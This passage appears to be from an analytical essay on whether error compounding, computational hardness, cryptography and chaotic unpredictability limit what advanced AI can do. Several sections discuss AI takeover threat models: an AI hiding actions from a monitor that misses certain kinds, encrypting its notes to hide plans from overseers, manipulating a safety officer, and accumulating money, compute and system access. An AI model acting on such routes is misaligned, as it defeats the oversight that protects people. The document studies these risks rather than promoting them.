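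The most clearly false assumption is that nobody corrects mistakes. As with the 50-step fraud in the discussion of hallucination, repairing nine errors in ten makes most attempts succeed. It cuts the error rate from 1% to 0.1% per step, so a 100-step task succeeds about 90% of the time.

But catching a fixed share of errors only postpones the problem. At an error rate of 0.1% per step, the success rate falls back to 37% after a thousand steps. A second, independent check that also catches nine errors in ten raises it to 90%, and each further check allows a task ten times as long. The number of checks needed per step therefore grows slowly, with the logarithm of the task's length. Making the checks independent is harder. A model that rereads its own work may well miss the same mistake twice, but a program that checks proofs or tests software doesn't miss errors for the same reasons the model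 does.

### Seventeen million lines

The longest chain of correct steps so far comes from mathematics. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found the proof with Claude, the company's model. It runs to about 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. The maintainers of Lean's mathematical library certified the proof a day later, after several independent checkers written in different programming languages had accepted it (Lean and Mathlib communities, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

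Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the proof has 175,187 files and that his own checks found no errors. If each file independently had a 99% chance of being correct, the chance that all of them were correct would be about 1 in 10^765. The compounding argument fails here because Lean rejects any file with a faulty step, so such mistakes had to be found and fixed before the proof could be released.

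Lean can't detect when an approach is leading nowhere, and Alpöge may have done much of the correcting there. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, stresses that Alpöge guided the model for months and argues that current AI could not have found the proof alone. Alpöge's own statement, quoted at length in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), partly supports this. Alpöge chose the two ideas to combine and the setting to try them in, but he also writes that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

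Other results needed less human help. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites Quanta Magazine, which contrasts Alpöge's long collaboration with the 377 results that OpenAI had released in October, most of them from a single prompt. *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (Häggström, 2026) gives the October figure as 722 manuscripts. It isn't clear how the two counts relate, but by either count, AI now commonly produces long mathematical arguments without a human involved at each step.

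### Coffee mugs

The same generation of models can fail at tasks a child can do. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 simple questions. In one, the model sees a picture and must count the coffee mugs in front that have no steam rising from them. In another, it must name the color of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

Kelly and colleagues grouped the questions into families of four close variants to measure each model's ceiling and floor. The ceiling is whether a model solves a problem at least once in several tries. The floor is whether it solves the problem every time, in repeated runs and in all the variants. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, and they solved every family at least once. When every try had to succeed, the average fell to about 86%. Across all 18 models, the gap between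 ceiling and floor ranged from 8 to 80 percentage points.

Each family of questions grew from one that at least one model had already got wrong in at least one of four tries, so the results exaggerate how often models fail at simple things in general. They are better evidence about the kind of failure. The best models could solve every family some of the time, so their failures were not due to a lack of ability.

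Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with images than with text. This may be because written steps can only build on what the model has picked up from the picture. If it mistakes a wisp of steam for background, a longer chain of thought will still start from a wrong count. The theorems about chain of thought don't cover this case, because they assume that the model has read its input correctly.

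### Which harms depend on reliability?

For an attacker who gets feedback and can keep trying, an AI's best performance matters more than its reliability. If an AI has a 5% chance of breaking into a particular computer, and failed attempts have no consequences, at least one of 60 independent attempts will succeed about 95% of the time. Unreliability therefore offers little protection against this kind of misuse. The same applies to designing a dangerous substance if a quick and trustworthy test exists, but much less if each test takes weeks in a laboratory.

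The risk of accidents depends on how reliably a model gets each case right the first time. A model that is right 99.9% of the time makes a thousand mistakes in a million uses, and being able to get those cases right on another try doesn't help the people affected. Humanity's First Exam is therefore more informative than the Riemann proof about whether to let a model read X-rays unsupervised. A proof checker couldn't catch mistakes in X-ray readings, and often nobody would notice a mistake until it was too late to correct it.

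Unlike the attacker, an AI that secretly pursued its own goals might not get a second try. Suppose it has to take 100 hidden actions, its overseers have an independent 2% chance of noticing each one, and they shut it down the first time they do. They would catch it about 87% of the time. The compounding argument's assumptions are more plausible here, since an AI can't easily undo being detected. But the figure depends as much on the overseers as on the AI. If their monitor is itself a language model that consistently misses certain kinds of action, the AI may be able to use only those kinds. And if they treat the first warning as a false alarm, the AI gets another try.

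## Does computational hardness keep a more capable AI in check?

An AI agent that can write out its steps and run programs can do whatever an ordinary computer can do in the time available. But some tasks seem to take too long on any computer, whatever program it runs. If an AI had to finish one of these tasks before it could do serious harm, we would have a protection that doesn't weaken as AI improves.

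Keith Adams, who helped start Facebook's AI research laboratory, argues along these lines in *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is* (2025), an essay for the investment firm Pebblebed. He complains that people who fear superintelligence reason from the word "intelligence", which has no technical definition, so nobody can prove anything about its limits. "Hardness" does have a technical definition, in which complexity theorists classify a problem by the best possible method for solving it. A hard problem is therefore hard for every solver, including one much smarter than we are.

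According to Adams, hard problems could confine an AI in two ways. We could deliberately build barriers from them, as cryptographers do when they design a cipher that an eavesdropper can read only by solving a hard problem. Even if we don't, an AI will keep running into hard problems, as people do, because they are so common in ordinary work such as planning delivery routes. Adams writes of boxes "that no intelligence can escape", but admits he has no finished scheme for using cryptography to make AI safe. He also thinks anyone who proposes drastic measures, such as banning whole branches of AI research, should first produce a theory as rigorous as complexity theory.

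Nathan Myhrvold, a former chief technology officer of Microsoft, drew a milder conclusion, which the writer Gwern Branwen quotes in *Complexity no Bar to AI*. Myhrvold argued that people who work on the hardest problems "need never fear for lack of work", at least for now, because theorists have proved that some mathematical problems will always be challenging or impossible for computers. Gwern replies that chess and Go are hard in exactly this sense, and computers beat people at both. In 2026, computers also overtook people in much of research mathematics.

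### From hard problems to small consequences

Adams and Myhrvold leave out most of the steps between "this problem is hard" and "AI cannot do much". Gwern supplies them, mainly in order to answer Ramez Naam, who used complexity to argue that an AI could not rapidly improve itself. Slightly condensed, the argument is:

1. Most tasks that an intelligent agent has to solve are NP-hard or worse.
2. Anyone can solve such a task only when the problem is small.
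3. So the most capable agent can solve problems only slightly larger than the others can.
4. Solving slightly larger problems brings only slightly larger rewards.
5. Slightly larger rewards make little difference in the long run.
6. So an AI that becomes the most capable agent will make little difference, and so will any number of such AIs together.

Gwern accepts that the conclusion follows, but thinks that each of the first five steps is doubtful or false.

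### Shortest routes and good routes

The traveling salesman problem, in which we look for the shortest route through a set of cities, is NP-hard, so we should not expect a fast method that is exact for every set of cities. A delivery company needs much less than that, and Gwern gives two figures that show how much less:

- Exact methods have found the shortest route through 85,900 cities. The method from 1962, which handles 20 cities in seconds, would have needed more than 2^85,900 steps.
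- For a map of 1,904,711 cities around the world, researchers had a route by 2007 that was within 0.0474% of the shortest. If the shortest route were 1,000 kilometers long, theirs would be at most 474 meters longer.

Mathematicians can make the second claim without knowing the shortest route. They drop some of the problem's conditions and solve the easier problem that remains, which gives a length that no route can be shorter than. They then compare their own route with that length.

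Satisfiability, the problem about lists of true-or-false conditions, is similar. Gwern cites a 2012 paper by Jussi Rintanen, whose planning program solved an instance with 19.89 million unknowns and 69.99 million conditions in 14.5 seconds, without undoing a single guess. Rintanen calls instances of this size extreme, but a program that had to try every combination could not have solved one with even 100 unknowns. Problems from real work usually have structure that a program can exploit.

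One can also replace a hard problem with an easier one. Gwern's example is a warehouse robot that navigates worse than a person. Its owners can paint lines on the floor for it to follow instead of solving computer vision.

All of this depends on where the problems come from. Quicksort, a popular way of sorting lists, is usually faster than merge sort, even though merge sort has the better worst case. But an attacker who picks the list can force Quicksort into its slowest behavior and tie up a server. A defender could likewise arrange for an AI to face only the bad cases, as cryptographers do. This is why Adams's deliberate barriers deserve more attention than his natural ones.

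### Where approximation stops

Adams could answer Gwern that approximation has limits too. Suppose we want to split the members of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. A method from 1995 guarantees at least 87.8% of the best possible number. In October 2026 OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. As Aaronson explains in *Shtetl-Optimized* (2026), the conjecture implies that improving even slightly on the guarantees of current methods is NP-hard for many optimization problems, and the network problem is one of them.

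This limit applies to any future AI unless P equals NP, but it is again a limit on guarantees. On a particular network, the 1995 method may find a split that is 99% as good as the best one without contradicting the theorem.

Chemistry supports Adams's argument better. Naam points out that simulating molecules is still hard, even though chemists now have trillions of times more computing power per dollar than they had in the 1950s. The fastest approximations are also the least accurate. An AI that wanted to design a dangerous substance might therefore have to test it in a laboratory, which takes time and gives other people a chance to notice. The delay would help, but it wouldn't stop the AI, because a laboratory test gives the answer without anyone solving the equations.

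### What more computing power buys

The third step in the argument is that the best agent can solve only slightly larger problems. Whether this is true depends on how fast the work grows. Suppose one agent can afford a trillion computing steps and another can afford a million times as many:

| Steps needed for a problem of size n | Largest n for the first agent | Largest n for the second agent |
|---|---|---|
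| n² | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000,000 |
| n³ | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 1.01^n | 2,776 | 4,165 |
| 2^n | 39 | 59 |

The argument is right in the bottom row, where an enormous advantage in computing power raises the limit only from 39 to 59, but it is badly wrong in the top two rows. Good approximate methods often run in polynomial time, so an agent that settles for a good answer instead of the best one can often move from the bottom of the table to the top.

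Complexity classes also leave out constant factors, such as hardware speed and code quality. Gwern notes that careful code and specialized chips can make a program orders of magnitude faster without changing its complexity class. Two agents can therefore face the same growth rate and still differ greatly in what they can do in practice. The weaker one might match the stronger in principle, but doing so could take more time and memory than it will ever have.

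Gwern adds that a capable agent can get more hardware. He answers the objection that an AI might have to stay on one computer by asking how intelligent it could be if it can't get out. This reply assumes much of what is in dispute. Complexity theory doesn't settle whether people can keep hardware away from an AI, because that depends on security and politics.

Constant factors can also make a theoretical breakthrough useless in practice. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, a central conjecture about hardness, was that satisfiability with n variables takes exponential time, at least c^n steps for some fixed c greater than 1. In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026), OpenAI announced that the hypothesis is false. Szeider (2026), in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that the new algorithm is faster than trying every combination only for problems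 with at least 2^131,071 variables or conditions. The observable universe contains only about 2^266 atoms, so the algorithm doesn't help anyone solve a real problem faster. Later versions may lower the threshold, as often happens with new algorithms, but it would have to fall enormously before the algorithm became useful.

An AI can also run into a proved limit. Multiplying two n × n tables of numbers takes about n³ steps by the schoolbook method. Aaronson (2026) reports in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that OpenAI's models found a method that takes about n^2.25 steps and then, in November 2026, proved that no method has a lower exponent. For n = 10,000, the new method takes roughly a billion steps instead of a trillion, ignoring constant factors, which could be large enough to cancel the gain. No future AI will improve on the exponent, but it is hard to think of a harm that this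 limit prevents.

### Small advantages and large rewards

In a contest the winner often takes most of the reward, however narrow the win. Gwern gives horse races, investing and shipping as examples. If a shipping company keeps $4 of every $100 it takes in and then cuts its costs by 1%, its profit rises by 24%.

Small advantages also add up. An investor who earns 8% a year instead of 7% has about 59% more money after 50 years. The effect is faster in repeated contests. By Gwern's figures, a chess program with a 94% chance of winning each game against the world champion would win a five-game match about 99.8% of the time.

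These examples all favor Gwern's argument. When nobody is competing, a slightly better answer may be worth only slightly more. But the harms people fear from AI mostly involve opponents, such as a bank's security team or a rival army, so the competitive cases are the relevant ones.

The last step, from one AI to many, also has a weakness. Producing a human Go champion means starting with millions of children and training the best for 15 years or more, whereas a program that plays as well can be copied to another computer. A billion AIs could change a great deal even if they solved no harder problems than people do.

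Our own species is probably the best evidence against the argument. A cat has 760 million neurons and a person has 86 billion, according to Gwern. People face the same NP-hard problems as cats, and there were presumably diminishing returns from additional neurons, yet people have remade the planet and driven many species to extinction. An elephant has about three times as many neurons as a person, so neuron count alone can't explain this, but whatever does explain it did not require overcoming the limits of computational complexity.

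### Hard for whom?

Aaronson, whom Gwern quotes, makes the same point about P versus NP. If P ≠ NP, the limit would apply to all classical digital computation and plausibly to human brains, so we can't learn from it how people and machines differ. It also doesn't rule out robots taking over the world, because they wouldn't have to solve every NP problem quickly. They would only need to be smarter than us, with "imperfect heuristics better than the imperfect heuristics" that evolution gave us. Aaronson adds that a proof of P = NP might hasten a robot uprising but wouldn't guarantee one.

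The argument from complexity therefore fails as a general argument that AI will have small consequences. But Gwern goes a little too far in suggesting that any one of his objections destroys it, because a defender could still make a narrower claim. Even if most tasks are easy, one hard step is enough to stop a harmful plan if the AI cannot skip it, approximate it or replace it with an easier one. The defender would need to give examples of such steps.

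### Secrets

Cryptography supplies the clearest cases where computational hardness limits the harm a more capable AI can do. If the only way to read a secret message is to solve a hard problem, an AI that can't solve the problem can't read the message. Approximation doesn't help, because a nearly correct key is normally useless. Good performance on typical problems doesn't help either, because the key is picked at random from a set designed to contain no easy cases.

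One cipher has a proof that it is unbreakable, even for an opponent with unlimited computing power. This is the one-time pad, and it works as follows:

1. The sender wants to send the four digits 0630, the time of an attack. Both sides already share a secret key of four random digits, 4821.
2. The sender adds the digits one by one without carrying: 0 + 4 = 4, 6 + 8 = 14, which becomes 4, and so on. The result is 4451. The receiver subtracts the key and gets 0630 back.
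3. An eavesdropper sees 4451. The message could be 0630 if the key was 4821, but it could equally be 1900 if the key was 3551. For each of the 10,000 possible messages, exactly one key gives 4451.
4. All the keys were equally likely, so every message had the same 1 in 10,000 chance of producing 4451. Seeing 4451 therefore gives the eavesdropper no reason to change any estimate of what the message is.

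A superintelligence could try every key, but it would only get a list of all 10,000 four-digit numbers. It might still guess the time of the attack from other evidence, but the intercepted digits would not help.

The proof holds only if the key is random, secret, as long as the message and never reused. If two messages share a key, an eavesdropper can subtract one ciphertext from the other, which cancels the key and leaves the difference between the messages. That is often enough to work out both. The pad also doesn't stop an attacker from altering the digits in transit. And the two sides have to exchange the key safely beforehand, which is impractical for a shopper and a website that have never dealt with each other.

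### Ciphers without a proof

Practical ciphers therefore use short keys for long messages and lack the pad's proof of security. Unlike with the pad, an attacker who tried every key could usually recognize the right one, because nearly all the wrong ones produce gibberish. But a common key length is 128 bits, which allows about 3.4 × 10^38 keys. A million machines that each tested a trillion keys per second would need about ten trillion years to try them all. The cipher is safe only if there is no much faster way to break it, and nobody has proved that there isn't.

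Checking a key is quick, so finding one would become easy if P equaled NP. Adams writes that discovering that P equals NP would break all existing practical cryptography. Nicky Mouha, a former cryptographer at the US standards agency NIST, is more careful. He says in Basu and Sabin's *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (2026) that almost all cryptography would be breakable in theory, "though not necessarily broken in practice". The algorithm that refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis supports his caveat, because it shows that a method can be fast in the theorist's sense but useless on any input that exists.

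Adams's case has a more serious gap. He treats NP-hardness as support for the security of cryptography, but a proof that P ≠ NP would not show that any cipher is secure. NP-hardness means that *some* inputs are hard. A cipher needs nearly all randomly chosen keys to be hard to find, and its owner needs a way to create a hard problem together with its answer. Researchers don't know whether P ≠ NP implies that such problems exist. Much of the cryptography on the internet also relies on narrower problems, such as factoring large numbers, which most experts do not think are NP-hard. Someone could find a fast way to factor without resolving whether P = NP.

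### How close is an answer on P versus NP?

P versus NP was still open in early December 2026, but a closely related problem, VP versus VNP, was resolved on November 23. It concerns two formulas for tables of numbers. If a 2 × 2 table has a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row, its determinant is ad − bc and its permanent is ad + bc. Larger tables have longer formulas, but the permanent still differs only in having no minus signs. Computers can calculate determinants quickly. For permanents, the best known methods take about 2^n steps for an n × n table, and in the late 1970s Leslie Valiant conjectured that no efficient method exists using only addition and multiplication. Theorists write this conjecture as VP ≠ VNP.

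Anthropic and OpenAI have released separate proofs of Valiant's conjecture. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains that Anthropic's proof shows that computing the permanent of an n × n table takes at least 2^(c(log n)^(4/3)) operations for some constant c. This bound eventually exceeds every polynomial, but it is very weak at ordinary sizes. If c is 1 and the logarithm is to base 2, a 1,000 × 1,000 table, which has a million entries, needs at least about 3 million operations. A cipher designer would need a bound closer to 2^128, which is still far beyond what complexity theorists can prove.

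In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) tracks his confidence that P ≠ NP. It was 97%, fell to 95% after the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, and rose to 96% with the proofs of VP ≠ VNP. A day later he wrote that he felt a proof of P ≠ NP was not far off. Even if he is right, such a proof would reassure cryptographers only a little, for the reasons above. Basu and Sabin also observe that AI could find shortcuts for the particular problems behind modern encryption even if P ≠ NP.

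### December 2026

On December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, they had each independently found weaknesses in part of the cryptography that secures internet traffic. The flaws are in the mathematics itself, so they existed before the tests.

The companies also say in the statement that they see no immediate threat to the public. They say the weaknesses don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards, newer methods designed to resist quantum computers, because those rely on different mathematics. The companies did not name the affected algorithms and are not publishing their methods.

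Weaknesses vary widely in severity. A shortcut that made the search for a 128-bit key 256 times faster would still leave the million machines with about 40 billion years of work, while one that cut the search to 2^60 steps would let them finish in about a second. The companies haven't disclosed where their findings fall in this range, but they seem to take the findings seriously, since both are moving their own systems to the new standards by the first half of 2027, several years sooner than they had planned.

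The new standards are safer, but they also rest on conjectures. Five days before the joint statement, Anthropic reported that its models had found a theoretical attack on standards of this type. According to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026), independent cryptographers judged the attack impractical. Anthropic says the attack is unrelated to the weaknesses announced on December 5.

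Adams wrote in 2025 that serious people were mostly not worried that strong AI would make cryptography obsolete. It hasn't, but some of that confidence was misplaced. As he emphasizes, a proof that a problem is hard applies to every solver. A conjecture that it is hard has much weaker support, because it rests on capable people having looked for a shortcut for decades without finding one. Anthropic and OpenAI say that cryptographic systems earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them. Until recently, only humans had made these attempts, so the record is least informative about an attacker who is better at mathematics than any human. Aaronson (2026) wrote in *Every call*, a week before the announcement, that it would be astonishing luck if every current protocol survived AI mathematicians unscathed.

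The protection also has to last for as long as the data must stay secret. *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the US National Security Agency called on December 2 for an immediate move to newer encryption, and that it warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to unlock later. Newer encryption doesn't protect a message that someone has already copied. The move is also slow, because many organizations don't know which algorithms they use and some would have to replace equipment.

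### Going around the cipher

An attacker rarely has to break a cipher to read a secret. Gwern lists methods that the National Security Agency used, according to the documents Edward Snowden leaked. The agency intercepted computers in the mail to plant devices in them, and it tapped the private cables between Google's data centers. It could obtain keys through legal orders, hacking or physical break-ins, and it could exploit flaws in widely used software before the public knew of them. None of these methods requires a mathematical breakthrough. Gwern concludes that the exact difficulty of factoring is often among the things that matter least to a system's security.

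The one-time pad does not protect against this either. Its security proof assumes that the key stays secret, and an AI that can trick a clerk into photographing the key does not need to break the cipher.

Adams's deliberate barriers have the same weakness. Suppose a laboratory sets its DNA-synthesis machines to make only what a safety officer has approved with a digital signature, a code that others can check but only the holder of a secret key can create. If forging signatures is hard, an AI cannot use the machines without the officer's key. This precaution is useful and would probably hold as long as the conjecture behind the signature does. But the AI could persuade the officer to sign a harmful order that looks safe, steal the key from a badly protected laptop, or order from another company that doesn't check signatures. The barrier covers only the actions that people have set up to require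 a signature.

Computational hardness can also protect criminals, or an AI that is hiding something from its overseers. Criminals who encrypt a hospital's files for ransom rely on the same mathematics that banks do. An AI could hide its plans by encrypting its notes or its messages to other copies of itself. Its overseers might notice that it was sending something they couldn't read and shut it down, but they would be no better than anyone else at breaking the cipher.

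## Do limits on prediction stop AI from outplanning people?

Faster computers and better methods can reduce the computational limits on prediction. But some predictions would remain impossible even with unlimited computing power, because nobody can measure the present precisely enough to make them. Planning usually involves prediction, so this might limit how far an AI can outplan people, however intelligent it becomes.

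### Pinball

A system is chaotic if small errors about its present state grow exponentially. Suppose an error becomes g times larger in each unit of time. An initial error e then grows to size E after

t = log(E/e) / log(g)

units. If E is the largest error we can tolerate, t is how far ahead we can forecast. To forecast one more unit, we have to make the initial error g times smaller, and to forecast ten more, g^10 times smaller.

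*You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, a 2023 essay from AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, describes a ball bouncing without friction between three round disks. The disks have a radius of 2 cm and stand in a triangle, 5 cm apart. The player wants to keep the ball between them for as long as possible.

1. Follow two balls on parallel paths a tiny distance d apart. They hit a disk at slightly different points, where its curved surface faces in slightly different directions. For a disk of radius R, the directions differ by an angle of at least d/R.
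2. A ball leaves the surface at the same angle at which it arrives, which doubles the difference. The two paths now diverge at an angle of at least 2d/R.
3. The next disk is at least a distance L away. By the time the balls reach it, they are at least 2L/R times as far apart as before. With R = 2 cm and L = 5 cm, that is five times.

The error therefore grows at least fivefold with every bounce, and a forecast is useless once the error is larger than a disk's radius:

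| Initial error | Bounces until the error exceeds 2 cm |
|---|---|
| 1 millimeter | 2 |
| 1 micrometer | 7 |
| 1 nanometer | 11 |
| 0.1 nanometers, about the width of an atom | 12 |

AI Impacts concludes that no intelligence could predict more than 12 bounces, because Heisenberg's uncertainty principle rules out locating the ball more precisely than an atom's width. This overstates the quantum limit, which is much less restrictive for heavy objects. For an 80-gram ball moving at a meter per second, the principle would allow an error of roughly 10^-17 meters, ten million times smaller than an atom. That extra precision would still add only about ten bounces.

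### What a superintelligence could not foresee

Heninger and Johnson (2023) argue in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* that chaos limits how well anyone can predict a system, so extra intelligence brings diminishing returns. This challenges the common assumption that a superintelligence could far outdo people at nearly everything. Their main example is the weather, where simulations of the atmosphere do well for a few days but after about ten days do worse than a guess based on the local climate.

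Heninger and Johnson acknowledge that the statistics of a chaotic system are often predictable even when its particular movements are not. A casino can't predict where a roulette ball will land, but with a 2.7% edge it can expect to make about $27,000 from a million one-dollar bets. In some chaotic systems, however, the statistics also change unpredictably.

Single neurons and small networks of neurons can also behave chaotically, according to Heninger and Johnson, though nobody knows how much this affects what people do. If chaos makes some of our behavior unpredictable, a superintelligence would find it harder to manipulate us precisely over a long period. Heninger and Johnson also suggest that chaos could make it very hard to copy a brain in software, and that human-level AI might be harder to build than people expect.

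The point about manipulation is reasonable, but the one about building AI is weaker. A reader commenting on *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* points out that chaos has no predictable useful effects beyond those of a random number generator, and any computer can have one. An engineer would need the brain's chaos only when trying to reproduce one particular person's thoughts.

### Can anyone model a mind?

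Landgrebe and Smith, whose book promises "artificial intelligence without fear", make a much stronger claim about the brain. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, examines their argument in detail. Rapaport is a computer scientist at Smith's own university. Slightly condensed, the argument is:

1. The only way to engineer an intelligence comparable to ours is to emulate the human "neurocognitive system" in software.
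2. This requires a mathematical model that predicts how the system behaves.
3. The brain is a complex system, and it is mathematically impossible to model such systems well enough.
4. So human-level AI is impossible, and so is anything more intelligent.

Landgrebe and Smith use "complex system" to mean, among other things, a system that we can't average over space and time without losing information, and whose behavior depends on more of its history than the last step or two. They compare human-level AI to a perpetual motion machine.

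Rapaport's main objection is to step 3, which could mean either that no known method can model complex systems or that no such method can exist. Landgrebe and Smith need the second reading, but their evidence supports only the first. They cite the halting problem as an example of the kind of impossibility they mean, but offer no comparable proof. They dismiss the idea that new mathematics might help, largely on the authority of the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg. Rapaport replies that hunter-gatherers couldn't have imagined calculus, so our failure to imagine new mathematics doesn't rule it out.

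He also doubts that AI needs a perfect model. Landgrebe and Smith want self-driving cars to be as reliable as a mathematical proof, but human drivers aren't that reliable, and a car that had fewer serious accidents than they do would be an improvement. Landgrebe and Smith's own examples of complex systems include steam engines and computers, which people have built. People also get by in a complex world with very partial models of it, so it isn't clear why a machine couldn't.

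Steps 1 and 2 conflate predicting a system with producing something that behaves like it. A weather simulation can produce a realistic storm without predicting any actual storm. Similarly, a language model can hold a conversation without being able to predict what a particular person would say next. Landgrebe and Smith thought it impossible even to begin collecting the data that a neural network would need to respond appropriately throughout any conversation. Rapaport, who doesn't believe that language models understand what they write, thought that ChatGPT was arguably already responding this way in 2023.

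Even if the rest of the argument worked, it wouldn't show that we have nothing to fear. As Rapaport remarks in passing, an AI that failed to understand a pun might still "rule the world".

### The AI engineer and the AI chief executive

The computer scientists Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over* (2022), accept that AI will surpass people at many things, including software engineering and hacking. They argue that it won't have a decisive advantage in long-term strategy. They are careful to add that they haven't proved this. Their case goes like this:

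1. The further ahead we look, the less anyone can predict. Beyond some point, the most sophisticated forecaster does no better than a simple rule of thumb.
2. Superior information processing is therefore worth most on tasks with a short horizon, such as designing a bridge, and much less in running a company or a country for a decade.
3. An AI that tried to take over the world would have to outplan people who have AI tools of their own for the short-horizon tasks.
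4. Since the AI's remaining advantage would be in long-term strategy, where intelligence helps least, it probably wouldn't be large enough to win.

In their terms, an AI engineer would be far better than a human engineer, but an AI chief executive might be hardly better than a human one.

The third step improves on the usual picture of unaided humans against machines. Barak and Edelman suggest, for example, that people could use AI to write software that is provably secure against certain attacks. The step assumes that the AI tools are loyal to the people who use them, which is doubtful if the tools and the rebellious AI are copies of the same model.

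Barak and Edelman cite test scores from the Swedish army. Doctors scored 1.2 standard deviations above the average man, chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees 0.85, and mayors 0.6. They argue that if processing information quickly were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1%, about 3 standard deviations above average.

Intelligence could still matter a good deal, because companies also want other qualities in a chief executive, and few candidates have them all. In the same figures, scores rise with company size, from 0.4 for chief executives with 10 to 24 employees to 0.6 and then 0.85 at larger companies. The figures cover only the range of human ability, so we can learn little from them about a mind far outside it.

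In the comments, one reader of Barak and Edelman observed that an AI needs to find only one long-range strategy that gives it a large advantage, so showing that most such strategies fail isn't enough. Another objected to treating science as short-term work. Richard Hamilton sketched a way to prove the Poincaré conjecture, a problem about three-dimensional shapes, long before anyone knew whether it would work, and Grigori Perelman later turned the sketch into a proof.

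### Forecasting contests in 2026

AI systems have recently caught up with the best human forecasters on questions that both can predict to some degree. The Metaculus Cup is a seasonal contest in which people and AI systems forecast about fifty events, such as who will win an election in Nepal. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes an earlier round in which people took the top two places and an AI came third. In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026) reports that no AI had won the Cup before.

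Luck can strongly affect results over fifty questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares teams instead of individuals. A team of ten professional forecasters led a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question, on a scale where 0 means the teams did equally well. If the teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time, so the result is a statistical tie. The professionals' lead had been 1.25 points in spring 2026 and about 20 points a year before that. But four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot in the summer round.

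The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports a similar result from another test, although its human forecasts date from 2024. Good Judgment objects in *Not So Fast* that this compares improving models with a fixed human baseline. Good Judgment has a business interest in human forecasting, but the objection is fair.

Two close rounds are too few to tell whether the tie means that people and machines have both reached a limit on prediction. Jutarnji list's *Stižu superprognostičari* (2026), a Croatian version of an article from The Economist, raises the question of whether there are limits that neither can pass. If such a limit is close, the bots' scores should level off near the professionals'. The Forecasting Research Institute thinks that AI may yet pull ahead.

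These contests don't test Barak and Edelman's claim, which is about plans that take years. For its spring round, Metaculus chose questions that would be settled within months, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Planning also requires conditional forecasts, because choosing between two actions means predicting what would follow from each. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) lists conditional forecasts among the remaining challenges for AI.

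An AI could gain an advantage over people in planning without predicting more accurately than they do. Alexander notes that a team of expert human forecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks. An equally accurate AI that is much cheaper and faster could compare thousands of possible plans and revise its forecasts every hour.

### Steering instead of forecasting

Chaos limits people as much as machines, so the advantage in a contest goes to whoever can predict further ahead. Suppose errors about some market grow tenfold every day. A trader whose initial errors are a hundred times smaller than a rival's can predict two days further ahead. That is a small gain from a hundredfold improvement, but it could be enough to make a fortune. Another comment on *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* argues similarly that showing a superintelligence wouldn't be omniscient doesn't show it would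 be only slightly better than us.

Control often doesn't require a long forecast. For example, a pinball player who can nudge the ball after every bounce can keep it among the disks indefinitely, even with equipment that places it only to within a millimeter, which is ten million times an atom's width. The error grows to about 5 millimeters by the next disk, but that is still much less than the disk's radius, and another nudge brings it back to one millimeter.

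Real players can't do this, so they stay away from the disks. AI Impacts explains that professionals catch the ball on a flipper and aim it at a ramp that scores points and returns the ball to the flippers. A capable AI could likewise choose plans that don't depend on anything unpredictable. It could start collecting money, computing power and access to other people's systems without knowing what will happen, because these are useful in almost any future.

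An AI could also act within the period it can predict. Barak and Edelman expect AI to surpass people in hacking, among other fields, and a break-in may take only hours. They mention other things a takeover might require, such as setting up companies and winning political campaigns in several countries. People already do these things without predicting years ahead, by watching what happens and adjusting.

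### Plans that need a long forecast

The limit does block a plan that the AI must fix in advance, can't correct later, and that depends on a particular chain of events. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) describes such a plan. An AI confined to a box makes a remark that slightly changes its keeper's tone of voice with the next person the keeper meets, which sets off a sequence of events that no human could follow. If small differences in human behavior grow as they do in pinball, no AI could plan such a sequence, however intelligent it was.

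Overseers can make an AI depend more on prediction by restricting its feedback. An AI that may send only one message and never learns the result has to rely on its forecast. If it can hold a conversation, each reply shows it how its last message was received, so it needs to predict only one exchange at a time. An AI that keeps its plan secret also has to rely more on its forecast, because each correction gives overseers another chance to notice the plan.

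Overseers face the same limit when they decide whether to release an AI. They can't foresee its effects on a billion users over ten years, and an AI adviser couldn't reliably predict them either. Overseers can steer too, by releasing the system gradually and withdrawing it if something goes wrong, but this works only while they can still withdraw it.

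## Do theorems rule out AI that improves itself?

How long overseers can keep steering an AI depends partly on how quickly its abilities change. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good suggested that this change might be very fast. He reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine better than people at every intellectual activity could design a better machine, which could design a better one. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". Researchers now call it recursive self-improvement, a term that also covers milder cases in which people still do most of the work or the gains soon stop.

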